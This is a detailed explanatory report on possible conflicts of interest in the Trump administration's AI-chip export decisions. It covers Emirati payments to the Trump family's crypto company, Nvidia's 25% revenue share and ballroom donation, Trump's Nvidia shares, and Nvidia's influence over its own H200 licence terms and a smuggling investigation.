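While Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking chips for G42, he was also an investor in a cryptocurrency company partly owned by President Trump's family. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle he backed, reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company, World Liberty Financial, which is run by members of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), Aryam signed the agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. The Wall Street Journal reported on the stake in early 2026.

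The New York Times had already examined another link between Emirati investors and the family's crypto business in September 2025. MGX, the Emirati investment company that later won favourable treatment in the July 2026 chip rule, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer keeps at a fixed price, here one dollar. Issuers usually back the tokens with cash or government bonds and keep the interest, so a $2 billion purchase can earn an issuer tens of millions of dollars a year while people hold the tokens.

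Trump's financial disclosure gives firmer evidence of what he received. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reported that his companies took in nearly $800 million from World Liberty in 2025, an amount shared with family members. This included more than $250 million from selling interests in the business. The sales figure may include part of Aryam's payment, but this is an inference from the dates and size of the deal.

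World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the Aryam transaction and that claims linking it to chip policy were "100% false". The White House also denies any conflict of interest. Wachsman's statement about who took part in the deal does not contradict the financial disclosure, which covers who profited from the company. Even if Trump knew nothing about the negotiations, his family's company took a large sum from a foreign official whose requests his administration was about to consider.

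The evidence that the money bought chips is much weaker, because it rests on timing and on Tahnoon's two roles. The Trump administration's first approvals, nine months after Aryam signed, left out G42. When G42 got a licence, it received the same allowance as Humain, which had no part in the World Liberty transactions. That is hard to reconcile with a simple purchase of favour. The July 2026 rule fits the suspicion better, since it gave G42 and MGX an advantage that no Saudi company received. But the UAE's military cooperation and its matching commitment could also explain that advantage, and BIS openly cited both.

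A lawsuit filed on 22 October 2026 may produce more evidence. J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the stablecoin company Circle, alleges that the Aryam and MGX transactions violated the Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting benefits from foreign states without Congress's consent. Greenberg sued on Circle's behalf, but Circle said it had not authorised the case or taken part in it. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the stake. Democrats will be able to order them when they take control of the House in January 2027.

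## What has the government received from chip companies while deciding on their exports?

Nvidia agreed to give the US government a percentage of its chip sales to China, openly in exchange for permission to export. It also gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. President Trump owns Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars, and in late 2026 he talked about the government taking a stake in the company. Nobody has shown that the ballroom gift or the president's shares affected a licence, though people understandably suspect it.

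### A percentage of sales to China

A revenue share is a percentage of licensed sales that a company pays to the government. Trump first asked for one in August 2025, on H20 sales. He wanted 20% but settled with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 15%. Mint reported that White House technology staff had not vetted the demand beforehand. AMD agreed to the same rate on its MI308 chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). Trump already had a higher rate in mind for better chips, and NPR reported that he would want 30% to 50% of sales of a weakened Blackwell.

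Trump set the government's share at 25% when he approved H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025. He had discussed the decision with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). A year later, Huang told two House committees under oath that "President Trump started at 50 percent", according to a transcript that Cameron quotes. Huang suggested 15%, the H20 rate, and accepted 25% when Trump decided on it. He said he would have liked a lower rate, but that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us".

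Huang had little to gain by inventing the 50% demand, because the claim embarrassed a president who had just helped him get his job back. His testimony is good evidence that Trump set the price himself and was willing to negotiate it.

The percentages in the deal apply to Nvidia's sales, which makes the payments much larger than if they applied to its profits, as some descriptions say. If a chip sells for $25,000 and costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and deliver, a 25% share of the sale is $6,250, or about 42% of the $15,000 profit. At the 50% Trump first asked for, Nvidia would have handed over $12,500 and kept $2,500 in profit.

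### Why the government could not simply charge for a licence

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA, the export control law, bars fees for licence applications. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports that both were obstacles to Trump's original demand.

The administration could argue that ECRA bans only charges for applying, and that Nvidia would pay on completed sales. But a charge on completed sales looks even more like an export tax. The cost of reviewing a licence does not rise with the price of the chips, so a percentage of that price cannot be a fee for the review. Derek Scissors, a China expert at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Los Angeles Times in August 2025 that 15% of sales was a tax whatever officials called it, and that he doubted the arrangement would last.

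Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, apparently warned the company that there was no legal or constitutional way simply to hand its profits to the government. Representative Gregory Meeks gave this account after questioning Teter behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. He said the administration then "concocted a workaround", according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Meeks is a critic of the deal and was summarising a private interview, but reporting from December 2025 had already described the same workaround and the same reason for it.

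The workaround is possible because most H200s are made in Taiwan. Nvidia sends them to the United States before China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. Nvidia exports them after the required laboratory tests. The government can call the charge an import tariff because it collects the money as the chips enter the country, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explained.

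Trump's January 2026 chip tariff suits this purpose well because its exemptions for domestic uses probably leave chips bound for China among its main targets.

The administration can reasonably defend the charge as an import tariff, since countries routinely tax imports and the laboratory tests give the chips a reason to enter the United States. The best argument against this defence is that Trump and Huang agreed on the rate as a condition of an export licence, weeks before the tariff existed. A court that considered the charge's purpose could conclude that it was an export tax collected on import.

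A court may never rule on the tariff. Nvidia has the most obvious reason to sue, since it pays the tariff, but it wanted the licences and could lose them by suing. Asked about a hypothetical sale of Blackwell chips to China, Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" with a request for the same 25%.

The arrangement also works against Trump's aim of moving chip production to the United States. The government collects its share of Nvidia's Chinese sales by taxing the chips when they enter the country, so it would have nothing to tax if Nvidia made and packaged them in Arizona.

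### How much the shares could raise

Nvidia disclosed about $60 million of revenue from the H20 licences it received in August 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). The government's 15% share would come to $9 million, well under half of what Nvidia gave for the ballroom. Meeks says Teter also objected to the H20 payment, so even that sum may not have reached the Treasury.

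The H200 has raised more money, but far less than it could have. Nvidia received its first H200 licences in February 2026 but shipped only a fraction of what they allowed because of Chinese restrictions. These shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July. Eastland reported that in the next quarter Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from its less advanced chips in China.

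The table shows what the government would receive from different levels of sales. According to Cameron, the Commerce Department has approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies. The $25,000 price is an assumption, and each $1,000 increase would raise the government's share by about $145 million.

| Sales to China | Value | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s under the August 2025 licences | $60 million | 15% | $9 million |
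| Less advanced chips, August to October 2026, if all were H200s | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |
| All 580,000 approved H200s, at $25,000 each | $14.5 billion | 25% | $3.6 billion |
| The whole Chinese market, by Huang's estimate, for one year | $100 billion | 25% | $25 billion |

The H200 figures are probably a little high, because customs officials charge the tariff on the value declared at import, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

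### What a percentage does to the decision

Suppose BIS is considering an application to sell 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each. The Treasury collects $62.5 million if BIS approves the sale and nothing if it refuses. More powerful chips sell for more, so the Treasury's revenue from approval rises along with the danger that export controls are meant to prevent.

Scissors thought that if the H20 deal lasted, the government might start taxing the exports of other prominent companies, or might charge only when it relaxed a security restriction. He compared taking that security risk for revenue to cutting the defence budget. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi made a similar point, saying that export controls were neither bargaining chips nor "casino chips".

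There is a reasonable case for charging companies for export licences. A licence is valuable because the government forbids everyone else to sell, and without a charge Nvidia's shareholders keep all of that value. A charge also makes American chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, which may reduce sales. If officials have already decided that a sale is safe, taxpayers might as well benefit from it.

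That reasoning works only if officials decide about safety first. With the H20 they arguably did, since Trump asked for money only afterwards. With the H200, Trump negotiated the payment while he was still deciding whether to allow the sales, so nobody can now tell what he would have decided without it.

The payments may also be a weaker incentive than they appear. Even $3.6 billion is small next to the federal budget, and neither BIS nor the departments that review licences keep the money. The president has the most reason to care, because he can present the payments as a good deal for the country. But Trump has so far refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, which would bring in far more. His demands look more like rent extraction, in which officials use the threat of regulation to obtain money, than like a company buying a favour.

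### The White House ballroom

In 2025 the administration demolished the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom costing about $300 million, funded by private donors. That October the top Democrats on three Senate committees wrote to Trump that about $200 million had come in, of which only $60 million could be "tied to specific donors". The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Senate Democrats Probe “Pay-to-Play Corruption” Behind Trump’s Privately Funded White House Ballroom* (2025) lists some known donors, including Google, Meta and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The senators argued that private funding let wealthy interests buy access to the president.

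That same month, Nvidia pledged $25 million, a twelfth of the cost, through the Trust for the National Mall, which was collecting the donations. The company asked to remain anonymous. Huang acknowledged the gift in October 2025 but did not give the amount (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*). The Washington Post reported the figure a year later from documents it had obtained, and Huang has since confirmed it to the Senate.

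Anonymity would have hidden the gift from the public and Congress, but not from the White House, which had asked for it. According to Mollman, Huang testified that he did not know who in the administration made the request, but that it was not Trump and, to his knowledge, not Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The White House suggested that Nvidia look at what other donors were giving, without naming a sum, and Nvidia's board approved $25 million. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report on the transcript, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika summarised.

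Nvidia made its pledge in October, and Trump announced the H200 decision five to ten weeks later, on 8 December. When Meeks pressed Huang on the short gap, Huang replied that the gift and the decision were unrelated, KPBS reported. Nvidia has said that its support for the trust was independent of its business interests.

The timing is suspicious mainly because, according to Meeks, the White House asked for the money while Nvidia and the administration were discussing chip exports. Whoever made the request, Nvidia had good reason to think that refusing might hurt it, so the White House could pressure the company without anyone mentioning the H200.

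Other facts count against the idea that Nvidia bought the licence with the gift. The government had already licensed the H20 in August, before the pledge. Trump then charged Nvidia 25% of its H200 sales, which would be odd if he thought the company had already paid. Companies that were not seeking chip licences also gave money, so donors may have wanted only to stay on good terms with the president. And $25 million is so little to Nvidia that it may have given the money without expecting anything specific, though the White House could still have seen the gift as a sign of loyalty and been influenced by it.

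No public evidence shows an exchange, which prosecutors would have to prove in a bribery case. The White House has not explained in detail how it came to ask Nvidia for money. The official who made the request could say whether anyone mentioned exports, but Huang says he cannot identify that person.

Huang may also have testified more carefully than he otherwise would have. His lawyer, Joshua Levy, told the committees that the White House Counsel's Office had emailed guidance before the interview but had not told Huang to withhold anything. According to a Politico report that Cameron cites, the office urged him to consider how public disclosures might affect national security.

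Some Democrats suspect that the gift also explains why Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, as Senator Raphael Warnock suggested on 3 December 2026. Huang said he could not speak for the president, but that Trump was proud of Nvidia and thought Huang was the right person to run it. He called the money a donation to "the United States ballroom", not to Trump's, according to Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO*.

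### President Trump's Nvidia shares

Trump's financial disclosures show that he owned Nvidia shares throughout the disputes over the H20 and the H200. The forms give only a range for each holding or trade, so every total is an estimate.

| Date | Estimated value of Trump's Nvidia shares |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million |
| End of 2025 | $13 million to $58 million |
| End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million |
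| 23 September 2026 | $6 million to $71 million |

Hindustan Times' *Trump held up to $62 million in Nvidia stock by August 2026* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, gives the estimates for 2024 and August 2026. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) gives the end-of-2025 range, and IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus* (2026) gives the September range, also from the Post.

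September's range is so wide because of how the Post calculated it. The upper figure, $71 million, is exactly the top of the previous range ($58 million) plus the largest possible purchases in 2026 ($17 million) minus the smallest possible sales ($4 million). The lower figure starts from the bottom of the previous range, adds the smallest possible purchases and subtracts the largest possible sales. The estimate therefore seems to ignore changes in the share price, which swung widely that autumn. It is better evidence that Trump had a large holding than of what the holding was worth on any given day.

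The biggest increase came in 2025. Nvidia's share price rose by 35% between January and mid-December, which would have raised the value of a $1.3 million holding to less than $2 million. Trump's accounts must therefore have bought most of the extra shares during the year in which he restricted exports of the H20, allowed them again and then approved exports of the H200.

The White House says that independent institutions manage the president's portfolio with computer models that copy broad stock indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) includes the full statement. The explanation is plausible, because Nvidia is so large that a fund copying the American stock market has to hold a lot of it. Managers moving a rich client's money into such funds would have bought the shares whatever the client was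 doing about export controls. The disclosures do not show that Trump chose any of the trades.

If independent managers choose the shares, Trump cannot have used inside knowledge of his own decisions to trade them. But he can still know from public disclosures that he owns them, and his decisions on licences can raise their value.

Most presidents since the 1970s have avoided this problem by holding government bonds or using a blind trust, whose owner does not know what it contains. Trump's children managed the trust that held his assets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Cuts Big Breaks for Businesses He Has Stakes In* (2025).

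Trump's potential gains from Nvidia's share price differed greatly from one decision to another. The shares rose 4% in July 2025 on the news that Nvidia could sell the H20 again. Based on the holdings he had reported for the end of 2024, Trump would have gained about $25,000 to $52,000. It seems unlikely that a billionaire would change export policy for that amount. When Huang returned to Nvidia on 23 November 2026, the shares rose by more than 30%, and CBS News estimated that Trump gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million in a day.

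Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told CBS News that in lobbying for that return Trump was "explicitly using his power as president to benefit himself financially". She was describing the effect of his action, and the disclosures cannot prove his motive. Even the top of the range for the end of 2025 is less than 1% of his net worth, which Forbes estimates at more than $6 billion. He also had an obvious political reason to want Nvidia's shares to recover, because their fall had pulled the whole market down. When Senator Jack Reed asked Huang whether he had ever discussed with Trump the possibility that the president would profit from Nvidia's gains, Huang answered "Absolutely not".

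Warnock said after the hearing that Trump had traded nearly $100 million of Nvidia shares since his re-election, and Trump accused him of lying, according to CBS News' *Warnock, Trump trade words over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate committee hearing*. The disclosures show more than 100 trades between January 2025 and September 2026, worth between $27 million and nearly $98 million in total, and Warnock used the top of that range.

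Several of Trump's appointees at the Treasury, and at the Commerce and State departments, which review chip licences, also reported owning Nvidia shares worth millions. Many have since sold them. Conflicts of interest among these officials could be harder to spot than the president's, because fewer people look at what lower-ranking officials own.

### A government stake in Nvidia

The Trump administration has been buying stakes in private companies since the summer of 2025. By late 2026 it had stakes in 41, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest investment was in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China, and days later he announced that the company had agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares.

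The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion that had already been set aside for the company, including grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. By April 2026 the shares were worth about $36 billion. Supporters can reasonably say that taxpayers, who would otherwise have given the money away, made a paper profit of $27 billion.

Shortly after the Intel deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a government stake in Nvidia was "not on the table right now" because the company did not need financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. But on the day Huang was reinstated in November 2026, Trump told CNBC that he "would have loved" a stake and was worried about being sued.

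IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Trump raised the idea of the government taking a stake in Nvidia and joked that the Justice Department might bring an insider-trading case against the government. He later told the New York Post that he had thought, "maybe I should do it". On 1 December Semafor reported that White House officials took the idea seriously but that Trump had not raised it with Nvidia.

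A government stake in Nvidia would affect export decisions more broadly than a revenue share does. Under the revenue share, the government earns money only when it licenses a sale to China. As a shareholder, it would gain from anything that raised Nvidia's profits and lose from anything that lowered them, including a smuggling investigation or a rule on renting chips abroad. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared this to a referee having a personal stake in the teams. AMD and other rivals would have to seek export licences from a government that owned part of their biggest competitor.

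The money would go to the public, not the president. But if investors saw a government stake as a promise of protection, Trump's own shares would rise too.

It is also unclear how the government would get the shares. Nvidia has no comparable package of CHIPS Act money that the government could convert into stock. CBS News put the company's market value at more than $3.7 trillion in late November, so a 10% stake would cost more than $370 billion, about 40 times what the government put into Intel. If Congress would not pay, the administration would have to persuade Nvidia to give up shares for nothing or at a discount, and export permission is one of the most valuable things the administration could offer in return. Even 1% of Nvidia would be worth about $37 billion, roughly ten times what the government would collect if Nvidia sold every H200 approved for China.

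## Can a company shape the terms of its own licences and the policing of them?

Nvidia helped to negotiate the conditions on its own H200 sales to China, at the invitation of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described this to House members under oath in December 2026. The public does not know whether the conditions changed as a result. Nvidia also approached investigators about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that the investigators suspected of passing chips to China. Anonymous officials say that the Commerce Department held back that investigation and many others. The department's leaders deny this.

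### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the sales, and left the details to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set them out in its rule of 15 January 2026, which moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In a BIS press release, Kessler argued that selling the chip "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

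An exporter gets case-by-case review only if it certifies that its sale meets a list of conditions. These are the main ones that BIS set:

- The exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that they need.
- The total processing power of a chip model exported to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that model to customers in the United States.
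- The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer may not let military users rent them.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A company that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.
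- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for China. To stay within the volume cap, Nvidia must have shipped about 1.16 million in the United States. The cap is based on all H200s shipped since the chip went on sale, so it does not shrink as American customers move to Blackwell.

The easier, case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring its H200s to the United States first. The buyer must also be in China or Macau. A Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, while the same company's data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

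Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Nvidia asks its Chinese buyer how it screens customers and passes the answer to BIS. BIS has promised to check the certificates routinely, by whatever method it thinks appropriate. The laboratory can confirm which chip is leaving the country, but not who will use it. The rule does not require anyone to inspect the chips after they arrive. According to The New Republic, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Teter did not know whether Nvidia had inspected any of the H200s it had shipped to China.

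### Bargaining over the licence terms

The rule requires "rigorous" screening of customers, but each licence has to spell out what that means. Nvidia spent the first weeks of 2026 arguing about it. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in early February that the government had been willing for about two weeks to approve sales to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Nvidia had not accepted the draft customer checks or some other terms, and was holding out for better ones.

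According to a Semafor report summarised by Freedom Bunker, officials had proposed that chip sellers identify the cloud customers before shipping and vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the identification requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. It also wanted the conditions on chips at the end of their working life to cover only those already under export controls.

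The choice of threshold could determine whether any customers are vetted. An approved buyer may take up to 75,000 H200s. If the threshold applies to that buyer's own customers and is set at 20,000 chips, the buyer could divide its whole allowance among four customers without vetting any of them. At 3,000 chips, it would need at least 25 customers to do the same. The published rule already required a list of intended remote users, so Nvidia was resisting a stricter version of something it had to provide anyway. Nvidia could still reasonably object that a cloud company's customers change all the time, so a list drawn up before delivery soon goes out of date.

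In January Teter joined a call with more than a dozen officials who were working on the terms. He mentioned a meeting with Trump and Jensen Huang about the sales and said of the president, "He wants this to go fast." Semafor's sources, who had access to a detailed account of the call, said the line went quiet. In another exchange, which Semafor viewed, Teter accused officials of misrepresenting Nvidia's products and Trump's policies.

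Trump had announced the sales publicly, so Teter may well have described Trump's wishes accurately, and a president can want speed without wanting weak conditions. But an official who then insisted on strict customer checks risked appearing to slow the president down. Career staff have little power to block a licence, so the remark could affect them even without a threat.

Some of the pressure for speed apparently came from inside BIS. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

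The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises Teter's sworn testimony that Kessler sent him the proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu, and the companies sent back edits. He combined their comments into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several government agencies. This may have been the same call that Semafor described.

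The committee claims in its heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony below it. Khaleej Times reported that it was not clear whether the Commerce Department had adopted any of the proposed changes. Finding out would require comparing Kessler's draft and the companies' edits with the final licences.

BIS told Semafor that agencies routinely work with individual companies on licence conditions, which often change in response to legitimate business concerns. It added that the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce approve the final versions. After Teter's testimony, the Commerce Department said the process had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions".

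The department's statement refers to "individual licence applicants". That is a fair defence of talking to Nvidia, the applicant here, because BIS negotiates with applicants all the time. It does not cover the Chinese buyers, whom the conditions were supposed to restrain. At least one of them, Alibaba, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. There is a case for hearing from the buyers, who would have to carry out the checks and know which ones they could manage, but officials heard their views through Nvidia, which wanted the deal to go ahead.

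### What the licence records show

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) took these figures from the files that Brian Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Cameron said nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, so about 300,000 must have been AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X.

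| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | 607,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

Tencent's total is twice the limit of 75,000 H200s per customer reported in Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), which cites people familiar with the licences. BIS may have treated Tencent's subsidiaries as separate customers, or the total may include AMD chips.

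All four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's list, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule. That may be true, because the rule excludes "military end users" as BIS's regulations define them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its rule, even though the Pentagon had identified Tencent as a military company.

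Nvidia's applications also named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast believes are fronts for smuggling. Teter testified that Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use them. When committee members raised the reports about the two firms, he questioned whether diverting chips within China mattered. An H200 that moves from one Chinese company to another stays in the country for which BIS licensed it, but the transfer could still breach the ban on military users.

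The approvals are better evidence of what Washington was willing to allow than of what China received, because a licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone to buy. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Beijing had not yet let its companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in China's own industry. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India.

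Sales picked up later in the year. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from its less advanced chips in China between August and October, enough to buy about 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, or a sixth of the number BIS had approved. Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships H200s to China. Reuters found that BIS had licensed distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn as well as the companies that would use the chips, so the approved total may also include some expected sales twice.

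By 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had permission for only a quarter of what they had requested, which suggests that BIS did not simply approve whatever they asked for. However, some of the remaining requests may still have been pending, and a company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for more chips than it needs.

### Nvidia and the Megaspeed investigation

BIS also investigates whether buyers break the rules, and Nvidia was in contact with its investigators too. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that there was no evidence it had diverted chips, according to ABC Color's *Secretario de Comercio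 niega interferencia en pesquisa sobre desvío de chips* (2026).

In 2025 Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed, and stopped her from leaving the country. She and a Megaspeed lawyer then discussed the Singapore investigation with Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives. Teter testified that he learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days, and soon afterwards to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

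By that account, the investigators protected their case. What happened afterwards is disputed. People told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that in the weeks after Teter's call to Kessler, BIS staff had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company. It is unclear whether Teter asked Kessler for anything specific.

The Justice Department took over the case, and some officials there feared that Kessler's contact with Nvidia "had tainted the investigation", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Freedom Bunker. The Commerce Department says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia and that the bureau follows the rules in its enforcement. Nvidia says it contacted the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

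A supplier can have good reasons to call investigators about a suspect customer. It holds the sales records, and it needs to know whether to stop shipping. But Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short.

Nvidia has also given two dates for ending its sales to Megaspeed. The company says it cut off all sales and shipments in June 2025, while Teter testified that he ordered a block in October. The dates may refer to different steps, such as an end to direct sales and then a formal ban. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Resellers could have supplied them, because Teter said he might not have told Nvidia's customers in South-east Asia about the block, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants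 gave US government feedback*.

Committee members asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia says he did not know about their affair when he called Kessler. Teter's answer damages his own employer, which makes it more credible, but he also had a reason to distance himself from Huang. He had confronted Huang over the affair and urged the board to act, and he believes Huang withheld information from him.

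Trump and his officials have disagreed about how seriously the affair threatened national security. In May 2026 a highly classified memo warned the president and others about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Jensen Huang has since told House members that she had unmonitored access to his devices in China at least once. Yet Trump played down the security concerns in November, when he intervened to get Jensen Huang his job back 11 days after he had resigned. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and the public cannot judge the accusation because it rests on classified intelligence.

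Huang's return also affects the policing of Nvidia. Trump stepped in on Huang's behalf while the Justice Department was investigating an Nvidia customer. This does not mean that Trump interfered with the investigation, but officials who decide how hard to press Nvidia now know how much he values its chief executive.

BIS relies heavily on exporters to police themselves, but after the interviews lawmakers believed that nobody at Nvidia was responsible for this. In Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the responsible person, and that Teter had said it "really wasn't him". Huang's prepared Senate testimony described a team that works to keep Nvidia's technology from bad actors. On 30 November, before either interview, Nvidia announced that it was adding compliance and security executives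 who would report directly to Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*.

### Reported delays at the Commerce Department

Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that the Commerce Department failed to carry it out each time. Their six high-level sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them.

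On 5 November, according to those sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over his department's failure to act, particularly on Megaspeed. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the trade representative sided with Bessent. The group then went to the Oval Office, where Trump phoned Elon Musk, who supported the curbs. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China". Trump decided to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back", and the others told him the president had already decided. Nothing had happened by 11 November, when Axios published the story.

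A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. In early December Bessent partly confirmed the dispute on the record. ABC Color quotes him as saying that the Treasury and the Defense Department had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed for months, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department.

Bessent's statement supports the claim that the Commerce Department was the obstacle, but not the claim that Lutnick ignored a presidential order. One of the Axios sources said Lutnick had previously met Trump alone and changed Trump's mind about the export limits. Some of what looked like stalling to other officials may therefore have been Trump reversing himself. Lutnick's reported argument concerned trade with China rather than Nvidia's sales, although Nvidia stood to benefit.

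On 3 December, CBS News reported a broader allegation from four people with knowledge of the department's enforcement work. They said dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had almost stopped in 2025, and frustrated investigators had begun taking their leads to the FBI. One said there had been 50 or 60 investigations, and that officials had cut them down after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Huang. Another said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. Three people had earlier given CBS News similar accounts of Teter's contact with top officials, including Lutnick.

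Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false", and Lutnick wrote "Fake News!" on X (Gupta, *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick denies blocking Nvidia chip smuggling probes*). Lutnick has agreed to answer questions at a public Senate hearing on 17 December. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not come, which Trump called "insulting" (RadarOnline, *Howard Lutnick Fires Back at 'Nasty' Media Reports*, 2026).

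The number of stalled cases comes from one anonymous person, and investigations can stall because the evidence is weak or staff have left, as several senior BIS officials did in 2025. Referring a case to the FBI is not suspicious in itself, since BIS can refer criminal cases to other agencies. But at least one of the cases was substantial. According to a former law enforcement official, the investigation of the server maker Super Micro Computer began at BIS. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies.

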